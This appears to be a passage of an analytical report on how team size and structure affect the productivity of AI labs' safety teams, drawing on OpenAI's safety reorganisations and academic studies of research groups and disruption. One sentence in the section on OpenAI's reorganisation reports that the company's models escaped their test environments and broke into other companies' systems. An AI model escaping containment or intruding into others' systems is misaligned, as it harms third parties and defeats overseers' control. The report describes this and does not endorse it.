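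Chen blamed the pace of releases and did not mention a lack of people. If he is right, hiring more safety staff would do little for this problem and might add to it. He told WIRED that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. That makes sense in the release example, where a team that joins at the start can run some of its 200 person-weeks of tests while the model is still in training, and can raise objections before other people have built on the work in question.

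The memo is a manager's explanation of his own reorganisation, and PYMNTS quotes no figures from it on delays or missed tests. Gizmodo offered a generous reading, that the places where a lab needs safety checks really do keep changing as it learns how to build its products. It also noted that nobody had direct evidence for the harsher reading, that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to launch faster.

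After teams merge, people have to learn who decides what, and for a few months they may coordinate worse than before. By August, according to Axios, WIRED was describing a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. It came just as the company discovered that those models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that it may have gone through this temporary disruption several times without keeping any one structure long enough to benefit.

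A company's structure belongs in A, as its culture does, so the merger's success or failure would be weak evidence about λ.

### Separate or merged safety teams

OpenAI made a similar change in 2024, when it moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation after the team's leaders resigned. Critics took this as more evidence that the company was not serious about safety. But several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". If the people who train models see the safety team as outsiders, every request takes longer, and the half hour per colleague in the example becomes an hour.

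A separate team may also find it hard to get resources. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team, which had its own leaders, a fifth of the company's computing power, but the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Tech Brew. The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2024 to promote its mission, had only seven employees when it was disbanded, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

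The main argument for separation is that someone must be able to delay or block a product. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* say that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to do this than one that reports separately. Glaese now answers for both research progress and safety, so when they conflict she has to overrule part of her own organisation. This makes decisions quicker, which is the point of the merger, but not necessarily careful.

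OpenAI's arrangements for severe risks raise the same question. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Neither disputes that different leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

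The Next Web makes a fair case for dividing the work by subject. A central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and its assessors often work far from the people who build the models. But no single team now sees all the risks together, and it is harder to tell who should raise the alarm. The coordination arithmetic supports dividing by subject only if the subjects are mostly independent. A model that can plan research and break into computers may be dangerous because of the combination, while specialists may each judge their own part acceptable.

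OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, after the change, because of the model's cyber capabilities. So the company could still act on a warning, though it has not said who made the decision.

The two kinds of safety work probably need different structures. Engineers who build safeguards into a release should sit with the people who train the model, because the two groups need to talk every day. Long-term researchers need little from the release teams except computing power and access to models, so keeping them separate adds little coordination work and may protect them from being pulled into the next launch. The people who decide whether a risk is acceptable need enough contact with the engineers to understand the model, but they shouldn't report to someone whose success depends on launching it.

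An earlier version of OpenAI's structure partly did this. According to Obsolete, a spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group. By the example's measure, a committee like this needs very little coordination, since ten members make only 45 pairs. Whether it can stop a launch depends on who appoints its members and whether the chief executive can overrule them.

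People also have to feel free to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, warn that fear and unclear rules can hold up safety work.

### One shared plan

Google DeepMind's safety team tries to reduce the need for coordination by agreeing on the plan in advance. It wants its work to contribute to one approach made up of many separate bets, and it publishes long roadmaps partly for this reason. It looks for recruits who already share its view that very capable AI may come soon and could be extremely dangerous. The team says its shared mission lets members coordinate in ways that other teams struggle to.

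A shared plan shortens conversations and makes some unnecessary. If it cut the time each person spends keeping up with a colleague from half an hour a week to 15 minutes, the working hours left to a single group in the example would peak at about 80 people instead of 40, with 1,620 hours a week instead of 820. A shared plan would also help divided teams, because two people who know how their projects fit together can work apart for longer.

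The team made these claims while recruiting, so it had an incentive to describe itself as harmonious, and it gave no measurements. Its staff also share a leader and a hiring process, which may matter more than the plan. Hiring for agreement also narrows the pool of candidates, and the team already finds few people good enough.

The team also admits that its focus on future systems has probably made it late to some valuable work on current models. A team with members who disagreed with the plan might have started that work sooner, but it would have needed more meetings.

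## Does output per researcher fall as research groups grow?

Only a handful of companies have safety teams, which is too few to compare output across team sizes. Universities have thousands of research groups, so academic science is the best place to look for measurements of λ.

Average output per researcher is easy to confuse with the output gained by adding one more. In university groups, the average sometimes falls even though each newcomer adds as much as the last one did, and sometimes holds steady while the gain from the next person drops sharply.

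### A threshold in British universities

In the coordination examples, every pair of colleagues cost the team an hour a week. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, made the opposite assumption, that every pair of colleagues who talk to each other adds something. If each member contributes a alone and each pair adds b, a group of N people has a total strength of

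S = a × N + b × N(N−1)/2

Dividing the group's total strength by its size, N, gives the average strength per head, a + b(N−1)/2, which is called "quality" in this model. Quality rises with each new member because everyone gains a colleague. But people can work closely with only so many others, so past some threshold the group splits into subgroups and quality roughly levels off.

Suppose each new member adds 20 to a group's total output through their own work (a) and 2 for each existing colleague (b), until the group reaches a threshold of 25 people. A group of 24 has a quality, or average output per member, of 43. The 25th member adds 68 (20 + 2 × 24), which raises quality to 44. Quality then stays at 44, so the 26th member adds only 44. Average output never falls, but the output each new member adds drops by about a third after the 25th.

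The 13th member also adds 44. A funder with one post to award should therefore prefer a group of about 13 to 25 people, then a larger group, then a smaller one. This is why Kenna and Berche define a subject's critical mass as half its threshold.

They tested the model on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded universities' submitted work in each subject. They measured quality by giving world-leading work seven times the weight of work recognised internationally. Across 42 physics groups, quality rose with group size up to 25 people, give or take 5, and then levelled off. The threshold was about 13 in applied mathematics and 41 in medical sciences. In pure mathematics, where people mostly publish alone or in pairs, it was 4 or fewer.

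The subjects closest to AI safety gave the least clear results. Computer science had three possible thresholds, at about 11, 33 and 49 people, which fitted the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche suspected that the field combines several subjects with different working habits. They left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern in it.

If the model holds, it is encouraging for a large team, because total strength above the threshold grows roughly in line with headcount, which means a λ of about 1. Kenna and Berche point this out in *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources*, also from 2010, and use it to argue against concentrating more staff in the biggest universities, since medium-sized groups would gain more from the extra staff.

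The main weakness is that quality may produce size, since good groups win money and attract good people. Kenna and Berche replied that quality would then keep rising with size up to the top of the scale, but it levels off well before that. Their reply rules out only the simplest version of the objection. The largest groups may be large because their universities teach many students in the subject, which would flatten the curve even if colleagues had no effect on each other.

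### Constant returns in Italy

Italy is a good place to check because its universities had little chance to compete for talent. The state set professors' pay by rank and seniority, all professors had the same teaching load, and universities received most of their money roughly according to size. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2012) used records from 2004 to 2008 of 39,508 scientists in 183 narrow fields at 77 universities. It measured output per head by citations, adjusted for each paper's field and year and divided among its authors.

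In each field, the study divided universities into large and small units and checked whether the large ones were more productive per person. It set aside 59 fields in which very strong or inactive scientists clustered in units of a particular size. Of the other 124 fields, 106 had no significant link between size and productivity, and in 18 the larger units were more productive. If output per person really doesn't change with size, one more person adds as much as the average member, and λ is 1.

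The test could easily miss a modest effect, though. In numerical analysis, 57% of the larger units had above-median productivity, against 42% of the smaller ones, and with only 47 universities a gap that size could be chance. At the study's significance level, chance would produce about 12 significant results in 124 fields, and roughly half of those would favour small units, but all 18 significant results favoured large ones. Size probably gives a slight advantage in more than those 18 fields.

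Setting aside the 59 fields may also have removed some real effects. Abramo and colleagues defined a top scientist as someone whose own output was in the top fifth of the field. If working in a large unit makes people more productive, large units will contain more top scientists for that reason, and the researchers would have set the field aside.

The Italian and British results look contradictory, particularly in physics, where none of the eight Italian fields showed an effect of size. *Academic research groups*, by Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), says that no quantitative evidence invalidates the threshold model. The Italian results are awkward for that claim, but the two studies measured different things. A British group was everyone a university submitted in physics, while an Italian unit covered one narrow branch of the subject and often had only a handful of people. Those people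 could also talk to physicists in other branches at the same university.

Other studies are just as divided. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* covers 51 papers, many of them on cost per unit of output rather than output per head. Of 12 papers on research teams, three found increasing returns, three diminishing returns and three constant returns. Two found that productivity rises and then falls, and one was unclear. Of 13 papers on whole universities or institutes, nine found increasing returns. A large institution may be more efficient even if its teams gain nothing from being large, perhaps because they share equipment and support staff. A second review, *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, found a threshold of around 5 to 8 members for research groups and no conclusive evidence of economies of scale.

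### One leader and a growing group

Most biology laboratories have one principal investigator, who leads the group and wins its grants, plus students and staff. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (*Research groups*, 2015) emailed 2,849 investigators at UK universities and got usable answers from 398. The average group had 7.3 people and published 22 papers in five years.

On a logarithmic scale, the slope linking papers to group size was 0.57. This slope is λ in the formula output = A × N^λ, where N is group size, so doubling a group raises its output by 48%. Most people would read this as evidence that big groups are inefficient.

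But Cook and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the raw numbers, which described them just as well as curved alternatives. A group published about 10.1 papers, plus 1.9 for each member other than the leader:

| People, including the leader | Papers in five years | Papers per head | Papers added by one more member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

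In these groups, papers per person fall with size because the leader's ten papers are spread over more people. Marginal output stays constant, as the next member adds 1.9 papers whether the group has 5 people or 20. A manager who saw only the middle columns might stop hiring for no good reason.

The biology figures suggest that a lab's output per researcher would fall if it added researchers faster than leaders. Suppose a safety team of 100 people consists of ten groups of ten. At those rates, it would produce 272 papers in five years. If it grew to 200 people with 20 leaders, it would produce 544, so λ would be 1. If it grew to 200 people with the same ten leaders, it would produce 462, so λ would be 0.76.

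The line doesn't prove that leaders personally produce ten papers, because an investigator's name also goes on work by collaborators elsewhere. The average paper had 9.3 authors, more than the average group had members. The slope was almost the same, 0.56, for only those papers on which the investigator was first or last author, the usual places for a project's leader. Investigators with unproductive groups may also have been less likely to answer. Investigators reported their group's size at a single point in time, but the papers came from the previous five years, so some of the sizes were wrong for the period. This would make the slope look flatter than it is.

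Citations per paper rose slightly with group size (slope 0.12). Adding that to the slope for papers gives a slope of about 0.7 for a group's total citations, so counting papers alone somewhat understates larger groups' output.

Cook and colleagues concluded that funders should support more investigators with small groups, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as an investigator. They also warned that recruiting more investigators would probably lower the average quality of investigators, which is already a problem for a lab short of experienced leaders.

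### More money for the same researcher

Funders usually decide how much money to give a scientist and let the scientist decide the size of the group. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who won grants from the country's natural sciences council in 2002. A grant twice as large went with about 32% more papers in animal biology, 31% more in ecology and 79% more in chemistry. Papers per dollar therefore fell as grants grew. In animal biology and ecology, an extra dollar went with only about 40% as many papers as the average dollar.

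Total citations came closer to rising in proportion to funding. Their slopes were 0.76, 0.73 and 1.14, and none differed significantly from 1, so the data are compatible with citations doubling when funding doubles. However, funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers on any measure.

Fortin and Currie also asked whether large grants produce the occasional big discovery. They compared the best paper by one well-funded researcher with the best paper by either of two researchers who each had half the funding. The well-funded researcher's paper received 14% fewer citations on average. Funding two researchers worked better because nobody knew in advance which researcher would do well.

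Their most useful test followed the same researchers from one four-year period to the next, and those whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more. Comparing researchers with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences in talent. But a committee may raise somebody's grant after an unusually good run, and a return to their normal output could then hide any benefit from the increase. The grants were also fairly small, and extra money may take longer than four years to lead to more papers.

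The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research on a much larger scale, and its staff have studied marginal returns directly. *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, by Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues, relates a researcher's funding to the citation impact of their papers. They fitted a Cobb–Douglas function, which has the same form as output = A × N^λ with money in place of people. The slope of the curve is the gain from one more dollar, which shrinks as funding rises. This kind of formula can't show whether returns suddenly collapse at some point.

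*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (2018) uses results from NIH to estimate that returns peak at about $400,000 a year per investigator, and proposes minimum and maximum funding levels. Above $400,000, the return per dollar falls, but a well-funded laboratory can still produce more in total than a modestly funded one.

NIH has twice tried to act on this evidence. According to Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*, a 2017 plan would have limited each researcher to the equivalent of three standard grants, affecting about 3% of researchers and paying for some 900 new grants. Famous scientists objected, and NIH dropped the plan within about a month. In June 2026 NIH asked for comments on a cap of two, three or four grants. It estimated that a cap would free $1.3 billion to $3.5 billion for about 1,900 to 5,200 more investigators,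 according to UCSF's *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator* (2026). NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports nearly 3,300 responses and notes that they are not a scientific survey.

The Good Science Project shares NIH's aims but thinks the evidence is weaker than NIH implies, because the studies show correlations and count papers and citations, which are poor measures of discovery. Paper counts are also hard to interpret when researchers hold several grants. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* points out that programme officers often credit a paper to the grant they awarded, even when its author holds others.

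Spreading money across more research groups also requires more people who can lead them. NIH can fund thousands more investigators because thousands already run laboratories or are ready to. An AI lab would need to find more leaders before it could divide its safety budget among twice as many.

### Urgent research and the number of authors

Much safety work has to be quick, but most studies of group size ignore speed. In an unpublished manuscript, *Faster alone vs. further together*, Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,537,284 papers written in response to 25 crises, including Hurricane Katrina, COVID-19 and the release of ChatGPT. They used the number of authors as the team size and measured speed from the date when most people became aware of the crisis.

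Papers with one author came out about 100 days sooner than papers by teams. Nearly all of that delay appeared between single authors and teams of two to four, and teams of five to nine took only 12 days longer than those. Papers by larger teams received more attention from other scholars, journalists and policymakers, but the gain followed the logarithm of team size. Going from 10 authors to 20 therefore adds about as much impact as going from one to two, so the gain per added author is about a tenth as large.

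Solo papers averaged 6.1 scholarly citations, papers by two to four authors 15.1, and papers by five to nine authors 25.0. If typical teams in the two larger groups have three and seven people, citations per author fall from 6.1 to 5.0 and then to 3.6. The gain from each added author also falls, from 4.5 citations between one and three authors to 2.5 between three and seven.

These figures don't measure output per full-time researcher, because a researcher can join several papers in a year and the seventh author may have contributed only an afternoon's work. Coles and colleagues also don't know whether larger teams produce better work or whether promising ideas attract more people. The corresponding author's record of highly cited papers predicted a paper's impact better than team size did. Team size ranked 11th of 13 predictors of speed, far behind the quality of government in the author's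 country.

A safety team would probably lose less time to coordination than these authors did. Academics facing a sudden crisis have to find collaborators, agree who does what and deal with several universities' rules. Colleagues in one company have already done most of that. Some solo papers may also be short commentaries, which take less time than experiments. Still, when a lab discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it has released, one researcher's rough note that evening may be more useful than a thorough study by ten people a month later.

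### Strong researchers attract larger groups

The studies disagree about the average, and they disagree even more about the next person:

| Study | Average output as size or funding grows | Output from one more person or dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Kenna and Berche | Rises to a threshold, then levels off | Rises, drops at the threshold, then roughly constant |
| Abramo and colleagues | Level in most fields they could test | About equal to the average |
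| Cook and colleagues | Falls | Constant, at about 1.9 papers |
| Fortin and Currie | Papers per dollar fall, citations per dollar less clearly | Below the average for papers |
| Lauer and colleagues | Falls per dollar | Falls as funding rises |
| Coles and colleagues | Falls per author | Falls as the team grows |

A hiring manager needs the last column, but selection bias distorts it most. These studies mostly compare different groups at one time rather than follow the same group as it grows. Strong researchers win more funding and attract more applicants, so their groups would be larger even if size had no benefits.

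Suppose two leaders both have a true λ of 0.5, but one has an A of 10 and the other an A of 20. The first leads 4 people, who produce 10 × √4 = 20 units. The second leads 16 people, who produce 20 × √16 = 80 units. Comparing the two groups would suggest that λ is 1, because the second has four times the people and four times the output. But if the first leader's group grew to 16 people, it would produce only 40 units.

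A sensible manager would choose these group sizes too. One more person adds about 2.5 units in either group, so moving somebody between them would gain almost nothing.

Good management therefore makes output per head look the same in large and small groups, whatever the true λ is. Italy's rigid system is useful evidence because its government wasn't trying to send people wherever they would add the most.

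Selection can also hide a benefit of size. Small groups with weak leaders tend to disappear, so the small groups that remain are better than a typical new one would be. In Kenna and Berche's chemistry data, the smallest group had ten people, and they thought most smaller groups had already disappeared.

A fair test would add people to some groups and not others for reasons unrelated to the groups' quality. Good Science Project suggests that NIH could do something similar by randomly assigning grant proposals to two tracks, one of which favors new investigators and people with a single grant. To test group size, a funder could hold a lottery for extra posts among groups that had all asked for one, and follow all of them for at least five years. It would have to keep the mix of senior and junior people the same, or it would be testing the effect of dividing one leader's time among more people.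 Reviewers who didn't know which groups had grown should judge the work.

Such a trial would need to be big. In Cook and colleagues' data, groups published 22 papers on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 19, and two extra people would add about 4 papers. To detect that reliably, a simple comparison would need roughly 400 groups with the extra people and 400 without. Comparing each group with its own past record would reduce the number substantially, because past output predicts later output fairly well. But a safety team of 200 people has perhaps 20 groups, so no lab could run this test alone.

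### From university groups to a lab's safety team

The largest group Cook and colleagues studied had 31 people, and the largest in applied mathematics had about 80. OpenAI's safety staff numbered about 200, according to a member of its board. None of the studies of groups covers a team growing from 100 people to 200.

A biology laboratory resembles one group inside a safety team, with a leader and a few people doing experiments. A university's physics staff is more like the whole team, because it contains many such groups that share a building and some equipment. Kenna and Berche's finding that returns are roughly constant above the threshold is therefore more relevant to enlarging a team that already has 50 or 100 people, while the biology results are more relevant to how many people each leader should supervise.

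Staff at AI labs also differ from members of academic groups. The average biology group had 3.0 doctoral students and 2.1 postdocs, who are researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates. Each postdoc added about 3.5 papers in five years and each student about 1.5. AI labs mostly hire salaried staff with some experience, who probably resemble the postdocs and may stay longer. The 1.9 papers per added member is an average across students and everyone else, so it probably understates what a good hire would add at an AI lab.

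Shared infrastructure should also help a lab team grow. If one engineer builds a tool for running safety tests, 100 colleagues can use it as easily as 20, whereas university groups often build their own. Computing power is different, because whatever one researcher uses is unavailable to the others.

Academics can also make up for a small group by working with outsiders. A typical biology paper has about nine authors, which suggests that they do. Much of an AI lab's work is confidential, so a small safety team that lacks a skill may have to hire for it. Growth could therefore be worth more to a small team in a lab than to one in a university.

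The biggest difference between university groups and lab safety teams is how much they depend on other groups. A university group that doubles can usually start a second project without permission, so the academic results probably apply reasonably well to safety researchers with their own projects. They apply much less well to release work, where teams depend on each other's decisions.

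## Do large teams produce fewer new ideas?

Studies of group size mostly count papers and citations, so a paper that opens a new field counts for no more than one that improves an existing method. A safety team could therefore grow and publish more while having fewer new ideas. A well-known study of scientific papers found this pattern, but critics think the pattern comes from how the researchers measured newness.

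Team sizes have risen steadily across scientific fields, and papers by larger teams tend to receive more citations. Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) summarizes these findings from Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi's *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007) and later studies. The average physics paper had 1.7 authors in 1960 and 8.0 in 2020, according to Zheng and Hou's *Synergy, not size* (2025).

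More citations don't prove better ideas, partly because eight authors have more students and colleagues who might cite their paper than one author does.

### The disruption index

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Bak and colleagues proposed self-organised criticality, a theory of systems that settle by themselves into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche. Most researchers who cited their paper did not cite the earlier work it drew on. Davis and colleagues cooled a cloud of sodium atoms until they behaved as one, a state called a Bose–Einstein condensate. Researchers who cite that paper almost always cite its predecessors too.

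Funk and Owen-Smith had devised a measure of this difference, the disruption index:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

The three counts refer to later papers:

- n_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite it along with one of its references, and two cite only its references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. If the first six had also cited a reference, D would be (0 − 8) / 10 = −0.8. Wu and colleagues call a paper with a high score disruptive, because later researchers use it in place of earlier work, and a paper with a negative score developmental, because they use it alongside earlier work.

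The final version of *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which Nature published in 2019, covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. The data include about 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, along with US patents and software projects on GitHub. For papers, team size meant the number of authors.

Disruption fell with each additional team member, dropping by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software between teams of one and teams of fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

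Scientists who like working alone might also be more likely to have unusual ideas. To account for this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and over 60% remained when they also controlled for topic.

However, the effect is tiny in absolute terms. For the same scientist, each extra author lowered D by 0.00018, so going from one author to ten lowered it by about 0.0016. If 1,000 later papers cite a paper or its references, D falls by more than that when one of them cites a reference as well as the paper, instead of the paper alone. The percentages are large because they come from ranking works by D, and most scores are so close to zero that a very small change moves a paper past many others.

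The result is also least certain in the fields closest to AI safety. It held in 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included engineering and computing. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the database covered only journals.

In patents, disruption fell with team size when Wu and colleagues counted citations by the applicants, but rose when they counted citations by patent examiners. They preferred the applicants' citations because examiners tend to cite competing inventions, not the ones an inventor built on. That is a sensible choice, but the reversal means that D depends on citing habits as well as on ideas.

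### Do longer reference lists explain the result?

If the paper with a D of 0.4 had listed ten more references, its D could have been zero, although it would contain the same idea. Suppose two of the six later papers that cited it but none of its original references also cited one of the new ones. Then n_i would fall to 4 and n_j would rise to 4. If ten other papers cited the new references but not the paper, n_k would rise from 2 to 12.

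Huang and Xie found in 47 million papers that larger teams list more references, and that average D drops steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, then stays near zero. They then deleted references at random from papers by two or more authors until the lists were as short as those in solo-authored papers. After that, D rose with team size instead of falling.

This is strong evidence that reference lists affect the comparison, but deleting references creates another problem because it raises D, and the largest teams' papers lose the most references. Deleting the ten extra references in the example corrects the score if they were padding, but if the paper really built on those works, deleting them makes a developmental paper look disruptive. Huang and Xie call the exercise a diagnostic and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

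They also proposed a new measure, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. They tested the measure on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. It ranked a breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94 to 98% of the time. The original index did so only 26 to 79% of the time, depending on the collection.

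Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu led the original study, so he has a stake in the answer, but they make a good mathematical point. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 40. Even if all 40 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper, the other 60 cite the paper but not the reference, so the score for that pair is (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2. A reference can produce a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper. Few of a famous paper's references have that many, so famous papers score high whether they overturned earlier work or extended it.

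The sodium condensate paper shows the problem. It extended the work of other physicists, who had made a condensate from rubidium. Its original D is −0.55, but it scores 0.61 on the new measure. Of 107 Nobel Prize papers with a negative D, 106 had a positive score on the new measure. Larger teams may also do better on it because their papers receive more citations, which would raise their scores even if their ideas were no newer.

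Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers by several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% most developmental, especially if they had ten or more authors. That supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. But the test did not look at the most disruptive papers, so it provides little evidence about whether small teams have more new ideas.

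Other researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) cites one regression study that found more disruption in larger teams and another that found no relationship. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes the debate as unsettled. Larger teams probably extend existing work more often, but the evidence that they have fewer new ideas is much weaker.

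### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents have become less disruptive over the decades. This is a separate claim from the one about team size, though people often discuss them together, and some criticisms of the disruption index matter much more for one than for the other.

Missing references mainly affect the claim that disruptiveness has declined. If a database has no references for a paper, n_j and n_k are both zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the apparent decline to errors of this kind. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the decline remains after removing papers without references. It adds that 20% of the sample in the 2024 paper was not research, including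 at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and comments.

Missing references could in principle also make solo authors look disruptive, since editorials usually have one author and few recorded references. But Huang and Xie left out every paper with fewer than five recorded references, and the original index still fell as team size increased.

The citation window is the number of years over which researchers count later papers. It matters when comparing old papers with new ones, because new papers have had less time to collect citations, but it makes little difference to the relationship between team size and the index. Huang and Xie tried windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, and the original index fell as team size grew in all of them.

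Citation inflation affects both claims. Scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists every year, which lowers D over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* found almost no time trend from 1995 to 2015 after adjusting for changes like these. Teams grew over the same decades, so pooling all years could make a change over time look like an effect of team size. Wu and colleagues checked separate periods and found the same pattern in each, so inflation alone probably does not explain the pattern.

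### Flat and hierarchical teams

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, measured how research teams divide their work using the lead ratio, the share of authors who took a leading role, such as conceiving, designing, supervising or writing. In a team of eight, the ratio is 0.125 if a professor has the idea and writes the paper while the other seven collect data. It is higher if most of the eight help to plan the study and interpret the results, and it is 1 if all eight lead.

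They took the roles from 89,575 statements in which authors described who did what. They then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers without such statements. The estimates correlated at 0.66 with the true ratios, so they are useful but rough.

Teams with a high ratio, which Xu and colleagues call flat, were more likely to combine topics that rarely appear together and less likely to write developmental papers. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. In hierarchical teams, the people in charge published more and those in supporting roles published less. These patterns remained when Xu and colleagues compared the same person in teams of the same size, although they say the causes are unclear. The finding about developmental papers uses the disputed index, unlike the one about unusual combinations.

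Large teams don't have to be hierarchical. In *Not Just Large*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that in 45% of papers from China, fewer than half the authors took a leading role, compared with 20% of papers from the United States. Large differences remained even when comparing teams of the same size, and they linked these differences to national culture and funding.

Suppose two of the four people on a safety project lead it. If the lab adds four juniors who only run experiments, the lead ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If two of those juniors also help design the study and write it up, the ratio stays at 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest giving junior scientists leading roles for this reason, and doing so would also give juniors practice at choosing research directions. But sharing the lead probably takes more of the seniors' time, which is already scarce.

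### Old colleagues and new ones

A growing team also contains more people who have never worked together. *Team formation and team performance* (Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2022) studied this in more than 43 million papers. It measured a team's freshness as the share of author pairs who had not written a paper together in the previous 20 years. Citations over ten years peaked when about 30% of the pairs were new, but in teams of ten or more they kept rising with freshness.

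A project of six people has 15 pairs. If one person is new and the other five have worked together before, five of those pairs (33%) are new. With three newcomers who don't know each other, 12 pairs (80%) are new. A lab that doubled its staff and spread the newcomers evenly would have many projects where half the people are new.

Teams with many new pairs seem to receive only modestly fewer citations. Going by the coefficients for teams of all sizes, a team with 80% new pairs receives about 9% fewer citations than one at the peak of about 30%, and a team of complete strangers about 16% fewer. A team with no new pairs receives only about 3% fewer, so a lab has little to gain from aiming for exactly 30%. New pairs also become repeat collaborators after a project or two.

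These figures measure citations, not new ideas. Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues cite a study of more than 480,000 physics papers in which teams with more new members did more original work. A lab might therefore accept slightly worse teamwork at first to get new ideas on exploratory projects, but probably not on release work.

### Does structure matter more than size?

Zheng and Hou argue that how people collaborate matters more than team size. They studied 14.3 million papers in 19 fields and calculated a "synergy factor" for each team size in each field. They report that this factor accounts for roughly 75 to 85% of the link between team size and disruption in fields such as computer science, physics and biology.

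Zheng and Hou calculated the synergy factor from how common each team size is in a field, assuming that scientists choose the sizes that work best. They did not observe how any team worked together, and they acknowledge that they inferred the factor and did not measure it directly. Every five-person team in physics therefore gets the same value, however well its members collaborate. Because the factor depends only on team size within a field, it can't show that structure matters more than size. Team size also still had a direct effect on disruption in 18 of the 19 fields after they controlled for synergy.

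Their results on individuals are more useful. Papers were more disruptive if one author had a record of disruptive work, and less disruptive if one was highly cited. Papers also scored higher when the exceptional author was listed first, as the person who did most of the work usually is. Some of this may again reflect citing habits, since a scientist who always writes short reference lists will tend to have a high D on both old and new papers. Still, a lab looking for new directions should probably not choose project leaders by citation counts alone.

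### Many small teams in one lab

None of these studies measured department size. A paper with four authors counts as the work of a small team whether they belong to a laboratory of ten people or a company of 5,000. A lab with 120 safety researchers could run 30 projects of four people or 12 projects of ten, and only that choice is close to what Wu and colleagues studied. If the lab doubled its staff and kept its projects at four people, their results give no reason to expect fewer new ideas from each project. Their results also don't give a value for λ, because D describes the kind of work a team does, not the amount.

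However, small projects inside a big company may have less freedom than independent small teams. Wu and colleagues found that small teams whose papers acknowledged funding from major government agencies developed existing work as much as large teams did. They suggested that cautious reviewers may favour safe proposals, or that teams may feel bound to the plan they promised. A four-person project that has to fit a lab's yearly goals could have the same problem.

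James Evans, a co-author of the study, said in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". A lab's projects are rarely disconnected, since they share models, managers and often a single plan. Google DeepMind's preference for recruits who share its outlook probably narrows the range of ideas further. A lab could let a few projects ignore the shared plan for a year or two, or pay outside groups to pursue ideas its own staff consider unpromising.

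John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that people in small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. A lab loses that advantage if it judges each researcher on whether this year's project worked.

A lab may need implementation work more than new ideas. That work is mostly development, which large teams seem to be good at. Development can also be outstanding science. Lin and colleagues found that Nobel Prize papers were three to six times as likely as ordinary papers to be strongly developmental, and more than ten times as likely to be highly disruptive.

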